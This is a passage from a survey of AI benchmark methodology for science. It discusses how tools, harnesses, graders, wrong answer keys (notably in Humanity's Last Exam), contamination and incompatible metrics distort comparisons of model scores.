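Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, tested ten models with four combinations of tools. Each model had to rate how innovative 300 papers are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The papers come from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The benchmark then converts the model's errors, relative to a reference rating, into a score. Five of the ten models:

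| Model | No tools | Web search | Database tools | Database tools and search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 28.1 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27.6 | 32.7 | 47.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.2 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 28.7 |

Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest of the ten models, but with the database tools it ties for sixth. A ranking from any one column would mislead someone who planned to use the models in another way.

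The large gains from the database tools are weak evidence of scientific taste. Gao and colleagues calculate the reference rating from seven measures, with 55% of the weight on citations, the journal, and the number of authors and countries. The tools return the citation count, the journal's name and the authors' details, so a model with tools can look up much of what determines the reference rating.

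The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 19.2 to 10.6 is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues had to switch off its temperature and reasoning settings whenever it used tools, because the combination caused errors, so the tools weren't the only change. After a full rerun, they concluded that the model really is worse with the tools. But the median error was 100% of the reference rating, and most of the errors were underestimates. An underestimate of 100% means a rating of zero, and zeros for a large share of the papers look more like failed output than poor judgement.

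Failed runs also make the table less fair. With web search, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned a usable rating for only 113 of the 300 papers, and Gao and colleagues averaged over those. *The Metanym Game* counted unreadable replies as wrong. Both rules are defensible, but a table shouldn't put the resulting scores in the same column.

Differences between fields also depend on the tools. With the database tools, Qwen-3.8-Max scored 70.4 in physics and 41.7 in chemistry. The tools fetch physics papers from NASA's astrophysics database and all others from the general database OpenAlex. But Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 15.8 in physics and 58.6 in finance, so a better physics database can't fully explain the differences between fields.

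### Harnesses

An agent works inside a harness, the software that presents the task, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. *SciWorkBench* ran four models in both Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and Codex, OpenAI's, on the same 98 tasks:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
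| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

GLM-5.3-Flash is almost level with the leader in one harness and last in the other. Seed2.1 Pro did better with Codex in biology and in chemistry and materials, but better with Claude Code in physics. *SciWorkBench* repeated few of its runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much results vary by chance. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated many of the combinations unchanged. Most of the runs were on software repair tasks. On the 45 hardest of these, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The part of their study closest to science is a set of 150 data analysis tasks, which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted twice in each harness. It scored 74.0 and 74.7 in Claude Code, 72.0 and 76.0 in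 mini-SWE-agent, and 71.3 and 75.3 in OpenCode. Two runs in the same harness differed by up to 4 points, while the averages for the three harnesses differed by about 1.

Other studies also find that the harness usually matters less than the model. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, found average harness effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. Repeating an identical run changed the overall score by at most 0.4 points, but it changed the score on a single task by 5.9 points on average. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared agents across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

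The fullest experiment on scientific material comes from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split every average score into

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. The interaction is the extent to which a harness suits one model better than another. These shares vary by task. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40%.

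Wang and colleagues also looked at why harnesses differ. On two of their four kinds of task, they could measure how often an agent delivered an answer separately from how good its answers were. The share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that an agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations.

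One of the larger gaps in Liu and Han's study may have a similar cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, and it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. Many of the very large effects of test conditions seem to come from missing answers rather than from the harness improving the model's reasoning. A similar problem may also explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 22.1 in Claude Code. Evaluators could easily check for this by publishing the share of tasks with a usable answer next to the score.

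### How graders go wrong

*Exact-match* grading costs little and always gives the same result, but it rejects correct answers that differ from the answer key. One HLE question uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The answer key is based on a maximum of 10⁷ cycles. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes 10⁶ as an equally standard choice, so a model that uses it loses the point even if its reasoning is sound.

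Exact match also accepts correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning. To measure how often this happens, Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE, 237 solutions in all. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of them, and language models did so independently in all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

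| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correct | sound | 130 |
| correct | contains an error | 24 |
| wrong | contains an error | 83 |

The models score 65% when only their final answers are marked, and 55% when their reasoning must also be sound. The second figure is less certain, because the physicists and the language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 cases in the middle row. The team picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the gap may be smaller on HLE as a whole.

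*Rubrics* award points for parts of a task and suit open-ended work. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide what earns points. In a sample task from *SciWorkBench*, an agent has to work out why some ruthenium catalysts last longer than others. The rubric gives 25 of 100 points for comparing five explanations and choosing one, and 20 points for auditing the data files, including reporting the exact number of worksheets and curves. If the agent chooses an explanation even though its own audit file reports a failure, it loses all 20 audit points and can earn at most 2 for the conclusion. A low score may therefore reflect the agent's bookkeeping more than its understanding of the chemistry.

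*Model judges* are language models that mark answers, with or without a rubric. They accept different wordings, but they have biases. *SciWorkBench* used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to apply its rubrics, and the same combination came first among the tested agents, with 57.38 against 57.31 for Claude Opus 5. The judge did not see the agents' names, but it could still favour work that resembles its own, and even a slight bias could account for a lead of 0.07 points.

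Yeadon and colleagues tested how well eight models, acting as judges, could find errors in the reasoning of the 237 solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed) was 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it. Guessing gives 0.5. But the judges only got better at catching solutions with wrong answers, where their catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, it fell by 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

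The team then gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the judges objected 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they objected 58 points more often, and in 83% of these new objections they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge with an answer key thus mostly checks whether a solution's answer matches the key, allowing for different wording, so it repeats any mistake in the key.

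### Swapping questions and graders

Benchmarks usually come with their own grader, so a difference in scores between two benchmarks could be due to the questions or to the marking. A crossed design separates these effects by using every benchmark's grader to mark the answers to every benchmark's questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) did this for five benchmarks that measure how readily models comply with harmful requests. Thirteen open models answered each request once, and all five graders marked the same answers.

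The graders disagreed widely. ForbiddenQuestions' own grader marked 97% of answers to that benchmark's questions as unsafe, while the other four marked 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Over the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied more when graders were swapped (median standard deviation of 15.5 points) than when questions were swapped (9.9 points). This pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

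The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly all combinations, but the middle of the ranking was unstable. One model tuned for finance moved across nine of the thirteen ranks. Models tuned for science could shift just as much, because a grader may raise or lower their scores for the style of answer they learned in training.

A scientific version might cross MMLU-Pro, HLE, SuperGPQA and *SciWorkBench*. This would take more work because a grader of harmful replies can judge any text, but a science grader needs an answer key or rubric for each question. The evaluators would have to rewrite multiple-choice questions as open ones and write rubrics for exam problems. They would then learn how much of the gap between MMLU-Pro and HLE comes from the grading, and whether a model that leads in chemistry still leads under a different grader. Graders will probably disagree less about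 a melting point than about whether a reply is harmful, but they might disagree just as much about a long analysis with several defensible conclusions.

### Errors that more questions cannot remove

A longer test reduces luck but not the effect of unsuitable conditions. If the conditions shift a model's score by b points, and v is the variance of a single question's score, then

average squared error = b² + v/n

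Suppose a length limit lowers a model's score by 3 points. On a test with 198 questions and a standard error of 2.5 points, the typical error is √(3² + 2.5²), or 3.9 points. With 100 times as many questions, the standard error falls to 0.25 points, but the typical error is still 3.0 because the limit still lowers the score. Averaging many runs doesn't help, since every run has the same limit. The only way to find such an error is to vary the condition and see whether the score changes.

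### The same setup or the best setup?

Using the same harness for every model seems fair, since adapting it to each model could amount to tuning it to the test. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest systems can do. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, similarly suggests using one strong harness to compare models and choosing a harness to suit the task in practical use.

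Even when two models run in the same harness, the choice of harness can change which model scores higher. On *SciWorkBench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scores 25 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash when both run in Claude Code, but 5 points lower when both run in Codex.

Taking each model's best result tends to overstate its score. If five harnesses are equally good for a model and each score has a random error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Models whose developers tried more setups would gain more. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this by choosing a harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, with all tasks that share a grading template kept in the same set.

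Scoring every model in the same two fixed harnesses, and repeating each run once, would already greatly improve a table of scientific models. Readers could see whether a lead holds in both harnesses and whether it is bigger than the difference between two identical runs. A developer who believes a model needs a special setup could add a third score, with the setup chosen on separate tasks.

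## Are the answer keys right, and have the models seen the questions?

Running every model twice in the same two harnesses doesn't correct for errors in the answer key, because evaluators mark every run against the same key. It also can't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it from its training data. Both problems are worse in some fields than in others, so they can make a model look stronger in one science than in another.

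### How wrong keys create a gap between fields

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in each of two fields. The answer key is wrong on 3% of questions in the first field and 20% in the second. If the model never matches a wrong answer in the key, it scores 0.90 × 0.97 = 87.3% in the first field and 0.90 × 0.80 = 72.0% in the second. The 15.3-point gap comes entirely from errors in the keys, and a longer test would not shrink it.

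More generally, let a be the share of questions the model gets right, w the share of wrong keys, and m the chance that the model's answer matches a wrong key. Then

score = a(1 − w) + m·w

The example sets m to zero. On a test with four options, some of the model's mistakes would match the wrong key by chance, which would make m about 0.03 and raise the second score to 72.7%.

Even a perfect model would score only 80% in the second field, so if several models level off near 80%, errors in the key may be the reason. Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. Two models that are right 90% and 80% of the time would score 72% and 64%. A model that has memorized the key is an exception, because its m is close to 1 and it gains points on the wrongly keyed questions, where better models lose them.

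### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's filter favoured questions with wrong keys, and the effect can be large. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong key and all of those stumped the models, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 27%. Human reviewers then had to catch the wrong keys, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

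That article reports an audit by FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science. FutureHouse used human reviewers and an AI analysis to compare HLE's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures from their own checks, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They also found that the 18% would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert were enough to reject an answer. That rule rejects more sound questions than a majority rule would. If three experts review a sound question and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will object 14% of the time, but a majority will object less than 1% of the time. But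 a majority rule can miss an error that only one of the three knows enough to spot.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Alibaba and its Qwen model group checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For the rest, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the question depends on unstated assumptions.

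Many of the 1,143 revisions may concern only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so 46% is not the answer key's error rate. The paper's results allow a better estimate. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 7.8 points on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of that exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%.

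| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse | biology and chemistry | answer wrong or misleading according to the literature | about 29% |
| HLE's developers | biology, chemistry and health | experts dispute the answer | 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| HLE's developers | all fields | experts dispute the answer | 15.4% |
| *HLE-Verified* | all fields | fault in the question, answer or worked solution, repaired | 46%, with another 28% uncertain |
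| *HLE-Verified* | all fields, text only | question or answer changed | about 26% (calculated from scores) |

The estimates differ mostly because the audits counted different things. Zhai and colleagues also used a strict standard, accepting a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. Even the lowest estimate is large compared with the differences between models in most tables.

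The faults also vary by field. Among the questions that weren't accepted unchanged, the reviewers judged wrong 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine. If the 668 accepted questions were spread evenly over the fields, the wrong answers would make up about 27% and 28% of all answers in those fields. In one medical question, the key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage behind an eye-movement palsy. In physics and engineering, the reviewers could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, but they marked most of the others as uncertain rather than wrong, so these figures don't show whether HLE's physics key is better or worse than its mathematics key.

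Correcting the exam raised every model's score. These are four of the seven models, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

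The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged, so someone who only wanted to know which model was best could have used the faulty exam. But scores on the changed questions rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science, so part of the difference between fields on the original exam came from its faults.

The gains may be somewhat overstated. Models proposed some of the repairs, and although human experts made the final decisions, a key that follows the models' suggestions will raise models' scores. The first-stage checks also drew attention to questions that strong models kept failing, so a wrong key that the models happened to match would have attracted less suspicion.

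### GPQA, SciBench and MMLU-Pro

GPQA-Diamond checks its answer key by keeping only questions where both expert checkers agreed with it. Suppose that 10% of the submitted keys were wrong, and that an expert chooses the keyed option 70% of the time if it is right and 15% if it is wrong. Both experts would then match 49% of the right keys and about 2% of the wrong ones, so only 0.5% of the questions that pass would have a wrong key. This depends on the experts making different mistakes from the question writer. If they share the writer's misconception and choose the wrong key 60% of the time, 7.5% of the questions that pass would have a wrong key.

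SciBench has 580 problems from ten undergraduate textbooks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, found errors in it while choosing problems for an experiment with simulation software. GPT-5.2 had answered about 75% of the problems correctly, and at least two graduate students in physics or applied mathematics reviewed each of the others. In one problem, event A has a probability of 0.8, event B 0.5, and at least one of them 0.9, and the task is to find the probability of both. The answer is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, which is what GPT-5.2 gave. The key has 0.9, which is impossible because the probability of both events can't exceed B's 0.5.

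Other SciBench problems refer to numbers from a previous question without giving them, or leave out a constant or a unit. The team found quality issues in three of the 107 problems in the final selection. This doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the selection favours difficult problems and nobody reviewed problems where GPT-5.2 agreed with the key.

The reviewers seem to have made a mistake of their own. In one problem, as the paper prints it, the model has to calculate how long a ball thrown upward at 20 metres per second takes to return to the ground. On Earth this takes 2 × 20/9.8, or 4.08 seconds. GPT-5.2 answered 4.04, and the answer key gives 0.68. The reviewers concluded that the model had used the moon's gravity, but that would give about 24.5 seconds. Either the key is wrong or the paper misquotes the problem.

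MMLU-Pro has a different weakness, in the extra answer options that a language model wrote for it. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but another option is "does not change". Even a model that can solve the question has to guess which of the two is marked correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks for flaws of this kind. It flagged 10% of questions in the original MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro as having a correct option marked wrong. These figures are rough, since the best model's judgments of writing flaws matched those of human reviewers only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53). But part of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro probably comes from such options, not from harder science.

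### Finding suspect questions from the models' answers

Expert time is expensive, so it helps to know which questions experts should check first. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can find candidates from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version in which the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

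P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, often by guessing, and d is the chance that an extremely strong model does. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models find the right answer and are marked wrong, so they match the key less often than weak models do.

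Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from questions that behave normally. They then fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare how well the two curves explain the answers:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood. The method flags a question if Δℓ is positive. Take a question with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25. With d = 1, a weak model (θ = −1) should match the key 34% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1.5) 96% of the time. With d = 0, the figures are 22% and 1%. If nearly all the strong models miss the question, the second curve fits much better.

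The audit used answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three are factual tests: GPQA-Diamond and multiple-choice versions of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH. In the other four, a model has to judge which of several replies is best. GPT-5.4 judged whether a key was wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. Of the 200 most suspicious keys, 95% were wrong, excluding questions GPT-5.4 considered a matter of taste. The method flagged 874 questions in all, and 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the questions it didn't flag.

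The results most relevant to science and mathematics are these:

| Source | Questions analysed | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1,296 | 5 (0.4%) |
| MATH | 4,861 | 21 (0.4%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 165 | 6 (3.6%) |
| JudgeBench, knowledge section | 97 | 14 (14%) |

The JudgeBench section takes its answers from MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel report that mistakes in MMLU-Pro's key reappear there. Anyone who builds a new benchmark from an old one copies its errors too. Error rates also vary between benchmarks in the same field. Fewer than 1% of the questions in the mathematics rows look suspicious, whereas the HLE audit rejected more than a third of the mathematics answers that it hadn't accepted at once. A survey writer therefore can't correct for wrong keys by applying a fixed percentage to each field.

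Land and Bikel count the six GPQA questions as false alarms, but they had no specialists to check them and assumed that the key was right. One of the six is about which of four molecules has a certain symmetry. The key's answer is a large molecule of fused rings, and the leading alternative among the models is triisopropyl borate. A chemist could probably settle quickly which is correct. Until someone checks all six, the audit suggests that GPQA-Diamond's key is mostly right, but not that it is free of errors.

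The method works only if models disagree. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer, usually the keyed one. The method can't detect an error that the models share with the key, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty textbook. It can also make a correct key look wrong if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. This could well have happened with the questions about metal-organic frameworks on which Song and colleagues' models shared a mistake. GPT-5.4 may share such errors too, so the 95% is not a fully independent check.

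Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models miss them is much simpler and works nearly as well, with wrong keys in 91.5% of the top 200. Both methods need many models. When the full method uses 57 models instead of 114, the share of questions in its top 100 with wrong keys falls only from 98% to 97%, but with seven models it falls to 71%. Auditors could get enough models for most scientific benchmarks if developers published their models' answers to each question.

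### Questions that the models may have seen

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The risk depends on where a field gets its questions. Old licensing exams and their answers circulate on revision sites. Solutions to physics and chemistry textbooks are also online, which is a particular problem for SciBench. Tests on molecules often use open databases, so a model may just have memorized a compound's solubility. Ho and colleagues suspected that something similar explained BioALBERT's unmatched scores.

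Questions made from research papers are harder to classify as seen or unseen, because a model trained on the paper has seen the result even if it has never seen the question. Recalling the result is legitimate on a test of knowledge, but on a test that asks a model to predict an experiment's outcome, recall would look like prediction.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect evidence that models have seen the questions. Balepur and colleagues searched Google for each question together with its answer, then used GPT-5 to check whether the results contained the question in the same or nearly the same words. Checking up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, they found 45% of MMLU questions and 24% of MMLU-Pro questions online. Questions from student exams, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites, turned up more often than questions written for AI research.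 Human checkers agreed with 86% of the reported matches but also found many copies by hand that the automated search had missed, so the true shares are probably higher.

They also compared the average accuracy of ten models on questions that the search found and questions that it didn't, in percent with standard errors:

| Benchmark | Found online | Not found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 85 ± 1 | 75 ± 1 |
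| ARC (school science) | 90 ± 1 | 87 ± 1 |
| SuperGPQA | 47 ± 3 | 48 ± 1 |
| SAT mathematics | 74 ± 4 | 79 ± 1 |

Only MMLU shows a large advantage for questions found online, and even there memorization may not be the cause, because websites for students mostly carry standard questions, which may be easier anyway. If memorization explained the whole 10-point gap, it would add about 4.5 points to the overall MMLU score (0.45 × 10). Removing the questions found online did not change the order of the ten models on the 12 benchmarks combined, presumably because all ten had similar access to the web. Comparisons between fields could still be skewed, because the share of questions online can differ from field to field. If 80% of a benchmark's medical questions were online but only 10% of its materials science questions, the same 10-point advantage would raise every model's medicine score by 7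 points relative to its materials science score.

### Old questions against new ones

Newly written questions are a more direct test, because a model can't have memorized questions that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Runcie and colleagues tested GPT-5 on questions about molecules newer than the model, so its high scores on them probably don't come from memory.

New exam questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a good design includes an earlier model that can't have seen either set. Suppose a recent model scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the earlier model scores 60% and 58%. The earlier model's 2-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are, which leaves 8 points that may come from exposure to the old questions. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful if they differ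 a lot in ability.

Without such a comparison, the reason for rising scores is unclear. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors published a version of the HLE paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It lists models released after the exam separately because their developers could have used the questions. The best earlier model scored 8.5%. Among the later ones, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 7.8%, so the availability of the questions didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, which may reflect better reasoning, exposure to the questions or both.

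Wrong keys can also help detect memorization, because a model that reasons well should not reproduce them. In Land and Bikel's audit, most reward models (models trained to rate other models' replies) agreed with the suspicious keys in the judging tests about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time. Its very large training set may have included the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests. Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

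HLE could serve the same purpose, since *HLE-Verified* includes both the original and the corrected questions. The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the changed questions. The higher-scoring models were mostly the stronger ones overall, so none of them stands out as Skywork's model does. Some agreement with the original answers is also expected, because a question can have faulty wording and a correct answer.

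### Private and refreshed tests

Benchmark developers can guard against memorization by keeping questions secret. HLE's developers hold back a private set, and a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones or tuned to do well on them. But outsiders can't check a private answer key. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit HLE only because 2,500 of its questions are public.

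Unchecked keys can also distort the comparison between public and private scores. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions, and 20% of the keys are wrong in both sets. It scores 40% on each. If it had memorized a tenth of the public answers, it would score 46% on the public set, a gap of 6 points. But if 30% of the private keys were wrong, a model that had memorized nothing would score 40% on the public set and 35% on the private one, and this 5-point gap would be hard to distinguish from the one caused by memorization. A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent experts check the private questions, on the condition that they keep them secret, and to publish the error rate they find.

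Benchmark makers can also keep changing the test. After criticism of HLE's answer key, Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update over time. They had already run a public review to collect corrections. New questions limit memorization until they spread online, but they need as much checking as the old ones. Compared with MMLU, MMLU-Pro has about half the share of questions found online but about twice the share with more than one correct option. It isn't yet safe to leave the repairs to language models. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model to fix badly written questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

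Every change also makes scores harder to compare over time. GPT-5.2's score rose 10 points when Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE. A survey that compared its 43.3% on the revised exam with Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4% on the original would put GPT-5.2 ahead, although Gemini leads on both versions. The cleanest solution is to rerun old models on each new version, but this is impossible once their developers have withdrawn them. If someone saved a withdrawn model's answers, they can still be marked against a corrected key, but they don't help with questions whose wording has changed.

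## Can scores from different fields be put on one scale?

Even if every answer key were right and no model had seen the questions, a table of scientific scores would still mix metrics. A chemistry exam may report accuracy, while a test on medical scans may report AUROC and a test on predicting solubility may report R². Averaging these scores would be misleading because 0.7 means something different in each metric, even though all three have a maximum of 1.

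| Metric | What it measures | Score without any skill | What can keep a perfect model below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | share of answers that match the key | 0.25 with four options, 0.10 with ten | wrong answer keys |
| AUROC | chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one | 0.5 | sick and healthy people whose data look alike |
| R² | share of the variation in a measured quantity that the model predicts | 0 | measurement error |

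R² compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured value, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average of the measured values. A model that does worse than always predicting ȳ gets a negative score, with no lower limit. If measurement error causes 20% of the variation in the measured values, even a model that predicts every true value exactly scores only about 0.8.

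A rough way to compare the metrics is to convert each score into how often the model would be right when sorting cases into two equally large groups. An accuracy of 70% on such a test needs no conversion. If the data follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to being right about 64% of the time, and an R² of 0.7 to about 82%.

Real collections of tasks use a far wider mix of metrics. *NatureBench* (2026) takes 90 tasks from papers in Nature journals and uses 81 different primary metrics. For some of these metrics, such as root-mean-square error, lower is better and the size of the number depends on the unit. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models*, which covers over 190 benchmark datasets, also describes a shift towards metrics specific to each field.

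### Correcting for chance

The simplest conversion subtracts what guessing would earn. If c is the chance level and s the score, then

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Scores can be rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 by subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus the chance level. An accuracy of 0.5 then becomes 0.33 on questions with four options and 0.44 on questions with ten. An accuracy of 0.7 on four-option questions becomes 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.4, while an R² of 0.7 stays the same because its chance level is already 0.

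For multiple-choice questions, the formula assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can only rule out two of four options on each question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. Its corrected score is 33%, as if it could identify the right answer to a third of the questions. The correction also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a corrected 40% on school physics is a very different achievement from a corrected 40% on unsolved research problems.

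### Standard scores and ranks

A standard score measures how far a model is from the average of the models tested:

z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

This conversion removes the units, but the result depends on which models are in the table. Suppose five models score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 in one field and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 in another. After the conversion, a 1-point lead in the first field counts as much as a 10-point lead in the second. If the first test has 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. A 1-point lead is well within that error, so the conversion gives noise as much weight as a real difference.

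Ranking the models also removes the units, and it works for any metric whose scores can be ordered from worst to best. But a lead of 0.1 points then looks the same as a lead of 40 points.

### Percentages of a reference score

Developers often put scores on a common scale by dividing a model's score by that of a human or a published method. However, a model can get a high percentage this way without any skill. Suppose the published method scores 0.85 and a naive one scores 0.80. A model that scores 0.78 reaches 92% of the published score, although it is worse than the naive method. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, many of the agents' best runs reached at least 90% of the best published score but were still below the baseline method they were given at the start.

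*NatureBench* uses a related measure, the relative gap

g = ±(m − r) / |r|

where m is the agent's result, r is the published one, and the sign is chosen so that a positive g means the agent did better. The gap depends heavily on how a result is expressed. If the published method is 99% accurate and the agent 95%, g is −0.04. Expressed as error rates, the same results are 1% and 5%, and g is −4.

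Claude Opus 4.7's median gap over the 90 tasks is −0.007, so on a typical task it almost matched the published result. Its mean gap is −4.54. *NatureBench* attributes the extreme gaps to very small published values in the denominator and reports no faults in the tasks themselves. Opus 4.7 ranks first of the twelve agents by median, but the older Opus 4.6 ranks first by mean. A task without a valid result counts as −1, so failing can lower the mean less than submitting a poor solution. GPT-5.5, for example, averages −3.14 on the tasks where it had a valid result and −2.81 on all 90.

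For these reasons, the team ranks agents by the share of tasks on which g is above 0.1, and also reports the share on which g is at least 0. For Opus 4.7, these shares were 17.8% and 47.8%. Whether an agent passes the 0.1 threshold still depends partly on how the paper expresses its result. If the published accuracy is 95%, even a perfect agent has a g of only 0.05 and can't pass. If the paper gives the same result as an error rate of 5%, an agent passes by getting its error rate below 4.5%. The threshold of 0 is safer, because matching the published result means the same thing in either form.

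### Two anchors for each task

In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) measured both a naive score and an expert score for every task. Their benchmark, STEMBench, has twelve research problems: four in particle physics, three in astrophysics and five in neuroscience. The team chose only problems that existing methods can solve to some degree.

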